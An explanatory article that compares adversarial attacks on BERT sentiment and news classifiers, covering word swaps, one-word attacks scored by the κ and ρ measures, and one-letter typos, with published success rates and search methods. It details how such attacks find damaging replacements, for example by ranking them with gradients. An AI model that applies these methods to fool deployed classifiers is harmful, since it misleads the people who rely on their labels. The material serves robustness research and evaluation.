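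BERT resisted TextFooler better than the two older types of neural network that Jin and colleagues tested. On Yelp, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network to 1.1% and an LSTM to 2.1%, while changing a smaller share of words (8.3% and 10.6%) than it did for BERT. The altered texts also mostly fooled only the model they were made to fool. When Jin and colleagues gave the two older networks the IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT, the networks labelled about 85% of them correctly. A swap that fools one trained classifier may therefore not affect another with similar accuracy.

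BAE's results on Amazon and Yelp are much weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Garg and Ramakrishnan used small sets of single sentences, with 900 for training and 100 for testing in each, rather than Amazon Polarity or Yelp Polarity. With 100 test sentences, chance alone could account for a range of roughly 27% to 46% around the Amazon figure of 36%, and 23% to 41% around the Yelp figure of 31%. The 900 training sentences are also a tiny fraction of the Yelp Polarity training set. BAE's 31% on Yelp is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 6.6%, because the texts, their lengths and the classifiers all differ.

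Garg and Ramakrishnan ran both programs on the same sentences, and TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy slightly more than BAE's replacements did. TextFooler lowered it to 30% on the Amazon sentences and 27% on the Yelp sentences. They suggest that replacements proposed by BERT have little effect on a classifier built from BERT because the two share most of their weights. BERT-Attack's results count against this explanation, since it also takes its replacements from BERT but lowered accuracy on Yelp Polarity further than TextFooler did. The version of BAE that could either replace or insert a word at each position was much stronger, lowering accuracy to 11% on Amazon and 16% on Yelp.

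### How many words the programs changed

A low perturbation rate can still mean many changed words in a long review. TextFooler reduced the classifier's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing 13.9% of the words, or about 21 words in a review of average length (152 words). It changed about 13 words per review on IMDB (6.1% of 215) and about three per sentence on MR (16.7% of 20). The Yelp result therefore doesn't show that changing one word is enough to break the classifier on most reviews.

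BERT-Attack needed fewer changes, about six words in a 157-word Yelp review (4.1%) and nine or ten in an IMDB review (4.4%). Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier's prediction for a long review depends on only a few words. This is reasonable, since six words are far fewer than 21, but most of these flips still needed several changes.

Multiplying two averages gives only a rough count. Suppose a program changes ten words in a review of 50 words and ten in a review of 250. The rates are 20% and 4%. Multiplying the average rate, 12%, by the average length, 150 words, gives 18 changed words, although the true number is ten in both reviews. If short reviews tend to have higher rates, as in this example, 21 is too high for Yelp. Even so, the average flip takes more than one word. One word is 13.9% of a text only if the text is about seven words long, and Yelp reviews are rarely that short.

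An average also doesn't show how much texts differ. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most successful attacks on misinformation classifiers changed a single word, while a few changed many. Yelp reviews could have a similar pattern, with one group that flips after one change and a few reviews that need many changes and raise the average. Two film reviews excerpted by Li and colleagues seem to belong to the first group. In one, the only visible change is "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. In the other, "story" became "plot" and the label went from negative to positive. Li and colleagues shortened both reviews, so the missing parts may contain further changes.

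The BAE results on Amazon and Yelp sentences are harder to convert into a number of changed words. Garg and Ramakrishnan plotted accuracy against the maximum share of words the program could change, and they discuss only a set of short questions that average under eight words. On those questions, the classifiers held up relatively well up to a limit of 20%, or one word, and the damage levelled off at 40% to 50%, or three to four words. The Amazon and Yelp sentences average 10 and 12 words, so one changed word is 9% or 10% of the text.

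### Why long and short reviews are hard to compare

Long reviews usually state their opinion more than once. If a customer praises the noodles, the staff and the price, replacing one positive word with a weaker one leaves the other praise intact. A program may therefore need to replace several words to change the classifier's prediction.

The same redundancy helps readers. Guo and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to label texts that their program had altered to fool BERT. It gave the original label to 94.7% of the Yelp reviews but only 66.2% of the MR sentences. The gap was about a quarter as large on unaltered texts (98.4% for Yelp and 91.5% for MR). Ten volunteers also did better on longer reviews, correctly labelling 90.6% of the altered texts from IMDB and 70.4% of those from MR.

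A longer review also gives the search more words to replace. With 50 candidates per word, a 20-word sentence has 1,000 possible one-word replacements and a 152-word review has 7,600. Each replacement may be less likely to change the longer review's classification, but whether that outweighs the larger number of replacements can't be determined from these counts alone.

TextFooler changed about 13 words in an IMDB review and about 21 in a Yelp review, although IMDB reviews are longer. In TextFooler's test, the classifier's accuracy before the attack was six points lower on IMDB than on Yelp, so it was probably less certain of many film reviews, and a review close to the decision threshold takes fewer changes to flip. BERT-Attack, however, changed more words on IMDB than on Yelp.

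The limit on BERT's input length can also distort the comparison. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 256 tokens. Words beyond such a limit may still count towards a review's length and so lower the perturbation rate.

### How long the program may search

A program that can submit more queries finds more flips. TextFooler needed an average of 827 queries for a Yelp review and 166 for an MR sentence. Length accounts for much of the difference, because the ranking step alone takes one query per word. With a limit of 200 queries, ranking leaves 180 for trying replacements in a 20-word sentence but fewer than 50 in a 152-word review, about enough for one word.

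Guo and colleagues gave TextFooler fixed limits, which they set separately for each dataset, and attacked BERT with 500 texts from each.

| Texts | Query limit | Attack success rate | Perturbation rate | Approximate words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 7.7% | 12 |
| Yelp | 400 | 63.0% | 8.0% | 12 |
| Yelp | 600 | 80.1% | 8.3% | 13 |
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 2 |
| MR | 100 | 51.9% | 13.9% | 3 |
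| MR | 150 | 73.2% | 14.9% | 3 |

The success rate on Yelp rose from 32% to 80% with the same classifier and reviews, and the average number of changed words rose slightly. Researchers usually average the perturbation rate over successful attacks, so the average for a short search covers only the reviews that flip easily, and a longer search adds harder ones. A program may have a low perturbation rate because it failed on the difficult texts. For this reason, Guo and colleagues left programs with much lower success rates out of their comparison of text quality.

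Singh and colleagues used a different kind of search, a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of altered versions of a text, combines the most promising ones and adds random changes. On MR, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 36.5% and changed 13.7% of the words, or about three per sentence. The genetic algorithm lowered accuracy to 19.5%, but it changed 20.7%, or about four per sentence, and used twice as many queries. It also didn't restrict part of speech or sentence similarity, so the lower accuracy isn't evidence that it found weaknesses that were harder to find.

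An attacker can do much of the search for effective swaps in advance. Enhos and colleagues first attacked a set of IMDB reviews and scored the swaps that flipped a BERT classifier's labels. Their program then tried the highest-scoring swaps on new reviews. It flipped the labels of 99.7% of them, using an average of 27 queries and changing about 5% of the words. The 27 queries exclude the preparation, but the result shows that the same swaps work on many reviews. Most of these swaps work in only one direction. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" was effective at turning positive labels negative, but the reverse swap did not reliably turn negative labels positive.

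Enhos and colleagues also reran the older programs on their own classifier, and some results differed greatly from the originals. In their rerun, TextFooler used 107 queries per IMDB review and changed 14% of the words, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 1,134 queries and 6.1%. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so 107 queries aren't enough to delete each word in turn. The rerun must have used shorter texts or a different procedure, so two results for "TextFooler on IMDB" can come from different tests.

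### Recent tests with only one or two changes

The 2026 test by Liang and colleagues comes closest to a one-word test on full reviews. Their program, PivotAttack, receives only the classifier's label, not its probabilities, and can submit up to 100 queries per text. Since it can't measure small drops in confidence, it repeatedly blanks out random words to find a small group that keeps the label stable when left in place. In the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", that group was "great" and "character". The program then replaces these words with near neighbours.

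Liang and colleagues attacked BERT with 1,000 texts from each dataset. The last column assumes that their perturbation rates cover only successful attacks, as is usual.

| Texts | Average length | Attack success rate | Perturbation rate | Approximate words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp Polarity | 133 words | 9.7% | 1.0% | 1.3 |
| Amazon Polarity | 79 words | 15.5% | 2.2% | 1.7 |
| MR | 18 words | 47.5% | 5.9% | 1.1 |

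Changing one or two words flipped the classifier's prediction for about one Yelp review in ten, one Amazon review in six or seven, and nearly half of the film-review sentences (MR). The order of the three datasets was the same for seven other programs under the same limit, and success rates across all eight were 6% to 10% on Yelp, 11% to 16% on Amazon and 36% to 48% on MR. DistilBERT's rates under PivotAttack were similar, at 8.6% on Yelp and 11.7% on Amazon. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a newer language model with 1.5 billion parameters, was harder to flip, at 3.9% on Yelp and 6.5% on Amazon.

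These figures are probably too low as a count of reviews that some one-word swap could flip, because 100 queries cover only a small part of the thousands of possible swaps in a Yelp review. They are probably too high as a count of errors, because PivotAttack takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours as candidates, and most of those aren't true synonyms. The 100-query limit is also much tighter for a 133-word Yelp review than for an 18-word MR sentence, so some of the gap between the two datasets comes from the search and not from the extra opinions in a long review.

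The effect of limiting the changes is clearest for LeapAttack, an older label-only program that both 2026 teams ran against BERT on Yelp. LeapAttack replaces random words until the label flips, then tries to undo some of the changes. Guo and colleagues allowed it 200 queries and any number of changed words, and it flipped 97.1% of the reviews, changing about 35 words in each. Liang and colleagues allowed it 100 queries and limited the share of words it could change, and it flipped 6.1%, changing three or four words in each.

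## Measuring how many words can flip a prediction

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) counted how often a single change was enough to flip a prediction, which the average share of words changed doesn't show. The paper comes from Lei Xu's group at MIT, a different team from the one behind *Elephant in the Room*. The group attacked a BERT classifier on film-review sentences from MR with TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, a 2021 program that can insert and merge words as well as replace them.

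| Program | Attack success rate on MR | Share of successes that changed one word | Share of correctly labelled sentences flipped with one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 27.5% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 59.6% |

The last column is the product of the other two. An edit counted as a success only if the cosine similarity between the sentence encoder's embeddings of the original and edited sentences was above 0.8.

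One-word successes were less common on AG, a set of news texts sorted by topic, where they made up 17.0% of TextFooler's successes, 35.8% of BAE's and 38.6% of CLARE's. In an MIT news article about the work, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) quotes a team member as finding a one-word change "most of the time". That is true of BAE and CLARE on MR, but not of TextFooler on MR or of any of the three programs on AG.

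These shares probably understate how often changing one word would flip a prediction, since TextFooler and BAE stop at the first set of changes that works rather than looking for the smallest. The shares also don't show which words cause the flips. Xu and colleagues therefore asked how many predictions each word in BERT's vocabulary could flip.

### Two measures, κ and ρ

A word w can flip a text that the classifier labels correctly if the classifier mislabels at least one version of the text in which w replaces a single word. A text of twenty words has twenty such versions.

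The single-word flip capability of a word w, κ(w), is the share of correctly labelled texts whose prediction w can flip. The single-word robustness of the classifier, ρ, is the share of all text-and-word pairs in which no version of the text flips the prediction.

Suppose a classifier has a four-word vocabulary and correctly labels three invented reviews. In the table, 1 means that the word can flip the prediction for that review in at least one position.

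| Review | awful | never | superb | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was lovely" (positive) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dull room, great food" (positive) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The waiter ignored us" (negative) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| κ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each cell covers four trial edits. Filling in the cell for "table" and the second review requires running the classifier on "Table room, great food", "Dull table, great food", "Dull room, table food" and "Dull room, great table". The cell is 1 even if only "Dull table, great food" flips the prediction.

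Seven of the twelve cells are 0, so ρ is 7/12, or 58%. The average κ is (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 5/12, or 42%, and the two figures add up to 1. This always holds. Let aᵢⱼ be the entry for text i and word j, with n texts and v words. Then κ is the average of a column,

κ(wⱼ) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

and ρ is the share of zeros in the whole table,

ρ = (1/nv) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − aᵢⱼ) = 1 − (1/v) Σⱼ [(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ] = 1 − (1/v) Σⱼ κ(wⱼ).

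The middle step holds because the average of 1 over all nv cells is 1. The expression in square brackets is κ(wⱼ), so ρ equals one minus the average κ.

ρ mixes two kinds of test. It gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight, as an average-case test would, but it places each word in the most harmful position, which is a worst-case search.

### Why exact measurement is slow

The toy table takes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 runs of the classifier. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, which Xu and colleagues cut to about 20,000 by leaving out punctuation marks and word fragments, so a 20-word sentence needs about 400,000 runs. On one Nvidia V100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI research, the runs took 415 seconds per sentence on MR and 115 hours in total, which implies about 1,000 sentences. The news texts took 197 hours.

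Full-length reviews would take much more computing time. A 152-word Yelp review has about three million possible one-word replacements, so testing 1,000 such reviews would take nearly 900 GPU hours at the speed BERT processes short texts, and BERT is slower on long ones.

Xu and colleagues shorten the search by estimating which replacements are most likely to work and testing those first. They replace one word of the text with BERT's marker for a blank, run the classifier, and compute the gradient of the log probability of the correct label with respect to the blank's vector. The gradient is a list of numbers that give the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in the blank's vector changes. For any word w, the estimate is

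log P(correct label | text with the blank) + g · (e(w) − e(blank))

where g is the gradient, e(w) is the word's entry in BERT's lookup table, and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose the classifier gives "The soup was", followed by a blank, a 70% probability of being positive. The logarithm of that probability is −0.36. Real vectors have 768 numbers, but this example uses two, with the gradient g = (0.5, −1.0). If the vector for "awful" differs from the blank's by (−0.8, 0.9), its difference has a dot product with g of −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3. Adding this to −0.36 gives an estimated log probability of −1.66, or a probability of 19%, so "awful" looks likely to flip the prediction. If the vector for "tasty" differs from the blank's by (0.4, −0.1), the dot product is 0.3 and the estimated probability is 94%.

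A 20-word sentence needs only twenty of these gradient computations, one per position. Dot products, which are fast, then give all 400,000 estimates. But the estimates assume that the log probability changes linearly between one word and another, which it usually doesn't, so the program uses them only to choose which replacements to test.

It sorts the replacements from the lowest estimate upwards and runs the classifier on each edited text until 512 in a row fail to flip the prediction. It then tries the words that have flipped the most other texts with the same label, each in its most promising position, and again stops after 512 failures in a row. On MR the procedure took about 12,000 runs per sentence, roughly 3% of the full number.

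Every flip the program counts is real, because it ran the classifier on the edited text. It counts any pair it never reaches as a non-flip, though some of those words would have flipped the prediction. The estimated κ can therefore be too low but never too high, and the estimated ρ is an upper bound. For BERT on MR, the program estimated ρ at 86.4%, while the exact value was 83.8%. The average κ was therefore 13.6% instead of 16.2%, so the program missed about one flip in six. On news, the estimated ρ was closer to the exact value, at 91.5% compared with 90.9%.

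*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) ranked swaps by gradient earlier, mainly to pick single letters to change. It computed the gradient at the original letter or word instead of at a blank. Xu and colleagues also tried starting from the original word, but for the same computing time the result was further from the exact ρ than starting from a blank.

### What they found for BERT on film reviews

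In the exact measurement on MR, 95% of the words in the vocabulary can each flip at least 12.4% of the sentences BERT labels correctly. The top 0.1%, about twenty words, can flip as many as 49.4%. ρ is 83.8%, which means the average word can flip 16.2% of the sentences. Equivalently, about 3,200 of the 20,000 words can flip the average sentence.

Almost any word can flip one sentence in eight, probably because the new word matters less than the one it replaces. A 20-word sentence may contain a single word of praise, which is lost when "carpet" or "Tuesday" replaces it. Sentences close to the 50% threshold would also flip easily. If this explanation is right, the 12.4% floor mostly measures how many short reviews depend on one word, and only figures well above it measure the effect of particular words.

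The percentages for the top 0.1% of words are probably the level a word needs to enter that group, and a few words may exceed them. On news the figure is 38.7%, yet Xu and colleagues give a κ of 49% for the word "Linux" on the same data. Chandler's article instead says that one-tenth of 1% of the words account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The MR results rule that out for text-and-word pairs. Even if each of the top twenty words could flip every sentence, they would make up only 0.1 / 16.2, or 0.6%, of the pairs that flip. Each top word can flip about half the sentences, but so many other words can flip some sentences that the top words' share of the total is tiny.

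All of these figures come from sentences that BERT had seen in training. Fine-tuning tends to leave wider margins on those sentences, which makes them harder to flip. On MR's test sentences, the estimated ρ was only 77.2%. Because this estimate is an upper bound, the average word could flip at least 22.8% of those sentences. The test estimate is more useful for judging how a classifier will treat reviews it hasn't seen.

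### An attack that changes one word

Words with a high κ make a cheap attack possible. Lei Xu had already proposed a one-word attack in a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, and the later paper develops it as SP-Attack (SP stands for single-word perturbation). The attack takes the fifty words with the highest estimated κ and considers each of them in every position, which gives 1,000 candidates for a 20-word sentence. It tests candidates drawn from this pool until it has found fifty that flip the label or has run out. From the flips it returns the sentence with the highest score on

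3 × (cosine between the old and new sentence vectors) − 20 × (perplexity of the new sentence / perplexity of the old one)

Perplexity is a language model's measure of how unexpected a text is, so a clumsy edit lowers the score.

SP-Attack flipped 93.5% of the MR test sentences that BERT had labelled correctly. CLARE flipped 90.0% with any number of changes and 59.6% with one. On SST-2, the other film-review set, SP-Attack flipped 82.1%, while CLARE flipped 87.5% with any number of changes and 57.6% with one. SP-Attack needed about 470 queries per MR sentence and CLARE about 1,460, but the 470 leaves out the computation needed to estimate κ beforehand. That estimate requires the classifier's gradients, which an outsider submitting reviews would not have. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list of damaging words and leak it.

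SP-Attack's replacements are much less restricted than TextFooler's, which is probably a good part of why it succeeds. TextFooler replaces a word only with one of its near neighbours, whereas SP-Attack can put any of its fifty words anywhere, as long as the new sentence's similarity to the original stays above 0.8. Changing one word rarely breaks that limit, since the rest of the sentence stays the same.

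### What readers thought of the edits

Xu and colleagues chose 100 sentences from each dataset on which TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all succeeded, and had two crowd workers rate each edit. The workers scored the edited sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for similarity to the original, and said whether they agreed that it still had its original label.

| Workers' judgement of the edited MR sentences | SP-Attack | CLARE | TextFooler |
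|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the original label | 93% | 83% | 69% |
| Similarity to the original (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.96 | 3.93 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.47 |

The similarity and fluency scores are nearly the same, and the two workers gave identical similarity scores only 42% of the time, so those ratings can't distinguish the programs. On the labels, SP-Attack and TextFooler differ by 24 points, which is too large a gap to be chance with 100 sentences each. This suggests that most of SP-Attack's flips on these sentences were real errors.

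The 93% may not hold for all of SP-Attack's successes. Sentences that three different programs can flip are probably the easier ones, and SP-Attack may have needed worse edits on the rest. The workers also saw a proposed label and could agree, disagree or answer "not sure". This format produces more agreement than asking readers to choose between positive and negative, as Garg and Ramakrishnan did. The published ratings include no unaltered sentences, so it isn't clear how far 93% is from the best possible score.

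The result also seems at odds with *Elephant in the Room*, in which readers chose the opposite sentiment for 40% of the texts from a program limited to one swap. SP-Attack may have done better because its last step can choose the most fluent and similar of up to fifty texts that flip the prediction, whereas a program that stops at its first success has only one.

### Why ρ and attack success rate can disagree

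Researchers usually measure robustness by how often attacks succeed. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which tested BERT on SST-2, defines it as one minus the share of texts on which an attack succeeds. This definition counts a text once whether one word or ten thousand can flip its prediction, while ρ counts every word that can.

In the toy table every review has at least one 1, so a perfect one-word attack would succeed on all three, for an attack success rate of 100%. A second classifier that flips on the first two reviews whichever of the four words is used, but never on the third, would have an attack success rate of only 67%. However, eight of its twelve cells would be 1, so its ρ would be 33%, against 58% for the first classifier. The second classifier is better against a determined attacker who needs one working edit per review, while the first is better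 against an attacker who can try only a few words.

Xu and colleagues' results for three classifiers on MR contain a real case. Both values of ρ are estimates.

| Classifier | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences | SP-Attack success | CLARE success with one word | TextFooler success with one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% | 59.6% | 35.6% |
| DistilBERT | 85.6% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
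| RoBERTa | 87.6% | 79.0% | 85.9% | 58.1% | 25.8% |

BERT is more robust than DistilBERT when measured by ρ, but much less robust when measured by SP-Attack's success rate. CLARE's one-word successes also indicate that BERT is more robust, while TextFooler's differ little between the two classifiers. Counting each text once can't fully explain the disagreement, because an attack success rate also depends on the attack. SP-Attack tries only fifty words, a different fifty for each classifier, and rejects edits below the similarity limit, whereas ρ covers the whole vocabulary with no such limit.

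Xu and colleagues conclude that ρ measures robustness to one-word changes better than attack success rate does. Apart from estimation error, ρ is more stable because it doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. But most of the edits it averages over are ones nobody would make, such as "Dull room, table food", so a classifier could raise its ρ by handling nonsense better without doing better on anything a customer might write.

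### Flips that a reader would accept

κ and ρ take no account of meaning. In the toy table, "awful" flips "The soup was lovely" because "The soup was awful" is a complaint, and the classifier is right to change its label. "Dull table, great food" is a real error, since the reviewer still likes the food. Both edits add 1 to the table and lower ρ by the same amount.

Correct flips, where the new word changes the text's true label, matter more for sentiment than for news. Of the ten words with the highest κ on MR, most are negatives such as "never", which can reverse an opinion in an ordinary sentence. On news, seven of the top ten relate to technology, and putting "Linux" into a football report doesn't turn it into technology news. Still, not all high-κ words on MR express negation or judgement. The top thousand include 516 nouns, 330 verbs and only 104 adjectives. An unknown part of the 16.2%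 average therefore comes from correct flips, and even a perfect classifier would have a κ well above zero.

A strict rule on meaning has the opposite weakness, since it can exclude swaps that would flip a prediction. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked an older convolutional network on film-review sentences, they allowed only swaps with a word-vector cosine above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and no changes to very common words. One or two swaps flipped the prediction for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the network had labelled correctly. One of these sentences called a film "intermittently pleasing" but mostly routine, and the attack replaced "pleasing" with "satisfying". The network wasn't BERT, so the 2% isn't directly comparable with BERT's 93.5%, but the gap gives some idea of how much the result depends on which swaps are allowed.

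κ also belongs to one classifier and one dataset, and has to be measured again for each new pair. It leaves out misspellings and any word that BERT reads in fragments, which includes many names of dishes and products.

### No κ or ρ for Yelp or Amazon

The study's sentiment data are film-review sentences and phrases from MR and SST-2. The July 2025 version, from the month *Expert Systems* published the paper, still has no product or restaurant reviews, and nobody appears to have published κ or ρ for Yelp or Amazon since. Later attack studies have mostly kept the older measures. For example, Singh and colleagues described their 2026 attacks on BERT by accuracy, words changed, similarity and number of queries.

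The closest result for Yelp is in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (2019). Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues replaced exactly one word in each of 100 reviews that all their classifiers had labelled correctly. Their BERT classifier was 93.7% accurate on unaltered reviews.

| How the word and its replacement were chosen | Reviews on which BERT's label flipped |
|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement (average of many trials) | 0.8% |
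| Any word, replaced by a synonym from a list | 6% |
| Word with the lowest attention weight, any replacement | 11% |
| Word with the highest attention weight, any replacement | 17% |
| Word whose blanking changes the output most, any replacement | 52% |
| The same word, replacement that keeps BERT's sentence vector closest | 50% |

About half the reviews (52%) have at least one damaging word for the single position tested, and testing every position could only raise that share. We can't calculate ρ from this result because the search stopped at the first word that worked. The 0.8% gives a very loose limit on ρ. A word flips a review at least as often in its most harmful position as in a random one, so the average κ on these reviews is at least 0.8% and ρ is at most 99.2%.

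With 100 reviews, the 52% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, far smaller than the gap between 52% for any word and 6% for listed synonyms. The 6% is close to the 9.7% that Liang and colleagues got on Yelp in 2026 with near neighbours and a limit of 100 queries, although the two searches differ in most other respects.

Hsieh and colleagues also asked readers to label the altered reviews. The readers' answers matched the true label 64.6% of the time for the edits in the 52% row and 68.8% of the time for edits made with the closest-vector rule. One edit changed "I truly enjoyed my visit here" to "I truly jammed my visit here", which makes little sense but hardly reads as a complaint. If the 64.6% held for every flip, replacing one word would have caused a real error on about a third of the 100 reviews.

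## Misspelling a word

κ and ρ don't cover typos. A customer who types "tasyt" still means "tasty", and most readers would take it that way. Most typos are therefore meaning-preserving changes, and a flip after one is usually an error. Typos also affect BERT differently from synonyms. A synonym usually replaces one familiar token with another, whereas a typo often turns one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones.

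### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

BERT's vocabulary has an entry for "inspire", with a vector that BERT learned from the many sentences containing the word. It has no entry for the typo "inspird". *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) shows that the tokenizer splits this typo into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd" (the hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word). The classifier then has to build a meaning from the vectors for these three fragments, which have little to do with inspiration, and from the rest of the sentence.

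The fragments of a misspelled word can also have meanings of their own. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show that BERT's tokenizer splits "rathee", a typo for "rather", into "rat" and "##hee", and "natuee", for "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". The tokenizer's longest-match rule works better for correctly spelled words such as "communicates", which becomes "communicate" and "##s".

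How much of a misspelled word's meaning BERT keeps depends on how many of the word's original tokens remain. In *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) misspelled adjectives from a list of positive and negative words. They used typos, such as a wrong key or two swapped letters, and stretched spellings from Twitter, such as "baddddd". They compared BERT's vector for each misspelled word with its vector for the correct one.

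| Effect on the tokens | Example | Share of typos | Cosine to the correct word | Sentiment still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks up a word that was a single token | "tasty" to "taaasty" | 36% | 0.29 | 56% |
| Replaces every token of a word that had several | "stun" to "stunn" | 14% | 0.41 | 65% |
| Replaces some of the tokens | "effectiveness" to "efectiveness" | 49% | 0.58 | 80% |
| Keeps all the tokens and adds more | "hilarious" to "hilariousss" | almost none | 0.69 | 91% |

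For comparison, the cosine between the adjectives and the unrelated word "the" was 0.69. Even an unrelated word scores this high because BERT's vectors all point in roughly similar directions. When a single-token word was misspelled, its vector ended up further from the vector of the correct spelling than the vector of "the" was. The last column covers only words that a classifier labelled correctly before the misspelling. Guessing between two labels would get about half of them right, so 56% means that almost none of the sentiment was left.

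Common opinion words such as "good", "great" and "awful", which matter most in a review, are single tokens, so they fall in the worst row of the table. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, similarly found that those that keep whole words as single tokens tended to be more vulnerable to typos.

Li and colleagues tested words on their own, but in a review the classifier can also use the surrounding context. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) tested how well BERT can use context to distinguish words that differ only in the order of their middle letters, such as "form" and "from". They blanked out one word in each of about 2.6 million sentences and had BERT choose between the possible words. It picked the right one 96.6% of the time.

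A misspelled opinion word is harder to recover from context than a word like "from". "Form" and "from" rarely fit the same gap, but "The noodles were" could continue with "tasty" or "nasty". The context shows which word the customer meant only if they express the same opinion elsewhere in the review.

### Why fragments help a search

Many classifiers before BERT had one vector per known word and a single "unknown" symbol for everything else. Such a classifier receives the same input for nearly all misspellings of "loved", whereas BERT receives a different input for each one.

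Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, turned this difference into a number, which they call sensitivity. For one sentence, it is

(number of distinct inputs the classifier receives) / (number of altered versions of the sentence)

and the sensitivity of a system is the average over many sentences.

The word "loved" in "We loved the pasta" could be mistyped as "lved", "loed", "lovd" or "lived". A word-level classifier converts the first three to the same unknown symbol, but "lived" has its own vector. The four typos therefore give the classifier two distinct inputs, a sensitivity of 50%. They give BERT four, a sensitivity of 100%. BERT splits each word into fragments that spell the word when joined, so two different spellings can't produce the same fragments.

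Someone looking for a typo that flips the word-level classifier's label gets only two tries. The classifier reads "lved", "loed" and "lovd" as the same unknown symbol, so if one doesn't flip the label, the others won't either. With BERT, another typo may still flip the label after one fails.

Pruthi and colleagues measured sensitivity with a word-recognition program in front of the classifier. This program lowers the measured sensitivity because it corrects many typos to the same word. When it passed words it couldn't recognise to the classifier, sensitivity was 11.3% for word-level classifiers and 30.3% for those that process letters or word fragments.

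### Searching for the worst single letter

The best-known result on typos and BERT comes from the same paper. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentences from SST, the dataset behind SST-2, then tried permitted one-letter edits on each test sentence until one flipped the predicted label or none were left. They skipped very common words and words of fewer than four letters. They also left the first and last letters of each word unchanged, because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are wrong.

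The table also covers a word-level LSTM. The second column is a count of the possible edits to one nine-letter word, "beautiful".

| Permitted edit | Ways to edit "beautiful" | BERT's accuracy | Word-level LSTM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 79.2% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 6 | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Drop a letter | 7 | 59.2% | 63.7% |
| Hit a neighbouring key | about 30 | 54.3% | 60.2% |
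| Add a letter | about 200 | 46.2% | 60.0% |
| Any of the four | about 240 | 45.8% | 58.6% |

BERT's accuracy falls steadily as the number of possible edits rises, while the LSTM's stays between 58% and 65%, as the sensitivity argument predicts. BERT and the LSTM differ in many other ways, but Pruthi and colleagues also tested an LSTM that processes words letter by letter. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 32.6%, a much larger drop than the word-level LSTM's.

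An accuracy of 45.8% corresponds to an attack success rate of 49%, so a one-letter typo could make BERT mislabel about half of the sentences it had labelled correctly. With two edits per sentence, accuracy fell to 24.6%. Running the text through a word-recognition program before BERT raised accuracy back to 75% for one edit.

In one film review sentence, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" turned the label from positive to negative, and so did changing "downbeat" to "dwnbeat". Neither misspelling changes the sentiment for a reader. In a small check, readers gave the original sentiment to 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, and to 49 of 50 unaltered ones, so most of these flips are real errors. The evidence is weaker for word replacements, where readers often disagreed with the original label.

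### Influential words and random words

Pruthi and colleagues' search shows that there is often a typo that makes the classifier wrong, but not how likely a customer is to make it. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by varying which word gets the typo. They computed the gradient of the loss for each token of an SST sentence to see where a small change would affect the loss most. They then put typos into the word with the largest gradient, the word with the smallest, or a random word.

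| Typos per sentence | Word with the largest gradient | Random word | Word with the smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

The 69.0% figure comes from the paper's main results and is a fall of 23.9 points. The paper's text gives the fall as 22.6 points, which matches the 70.3% in a separate comparison of BERT with two older networks. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

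One typo in the least influential word lowered the score by 1.2 points, about a twentieth of the drop from a typo in the most influential word. Even ten typos lowered it by only 9 points when they were all in unimportant words.

The figures for random words probably overstate how much an average typo reduces accuracy, because Sun and colleagues' program picks the word at random but then tries several typos in it, stopping as soon as one flips the label. The 39.3% accuracy in the last row supports this reading. A classifier that has lost all information about a sentence should be right about half the time, so accuracy well below that suggests that the program was selecting typos that push the label the wrong way.

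Most of the typos' effect was specific to BERT. When Sun and colleagues tested an older network with one vector per word on typos made to cause errors in BERT, its accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 79.0%.

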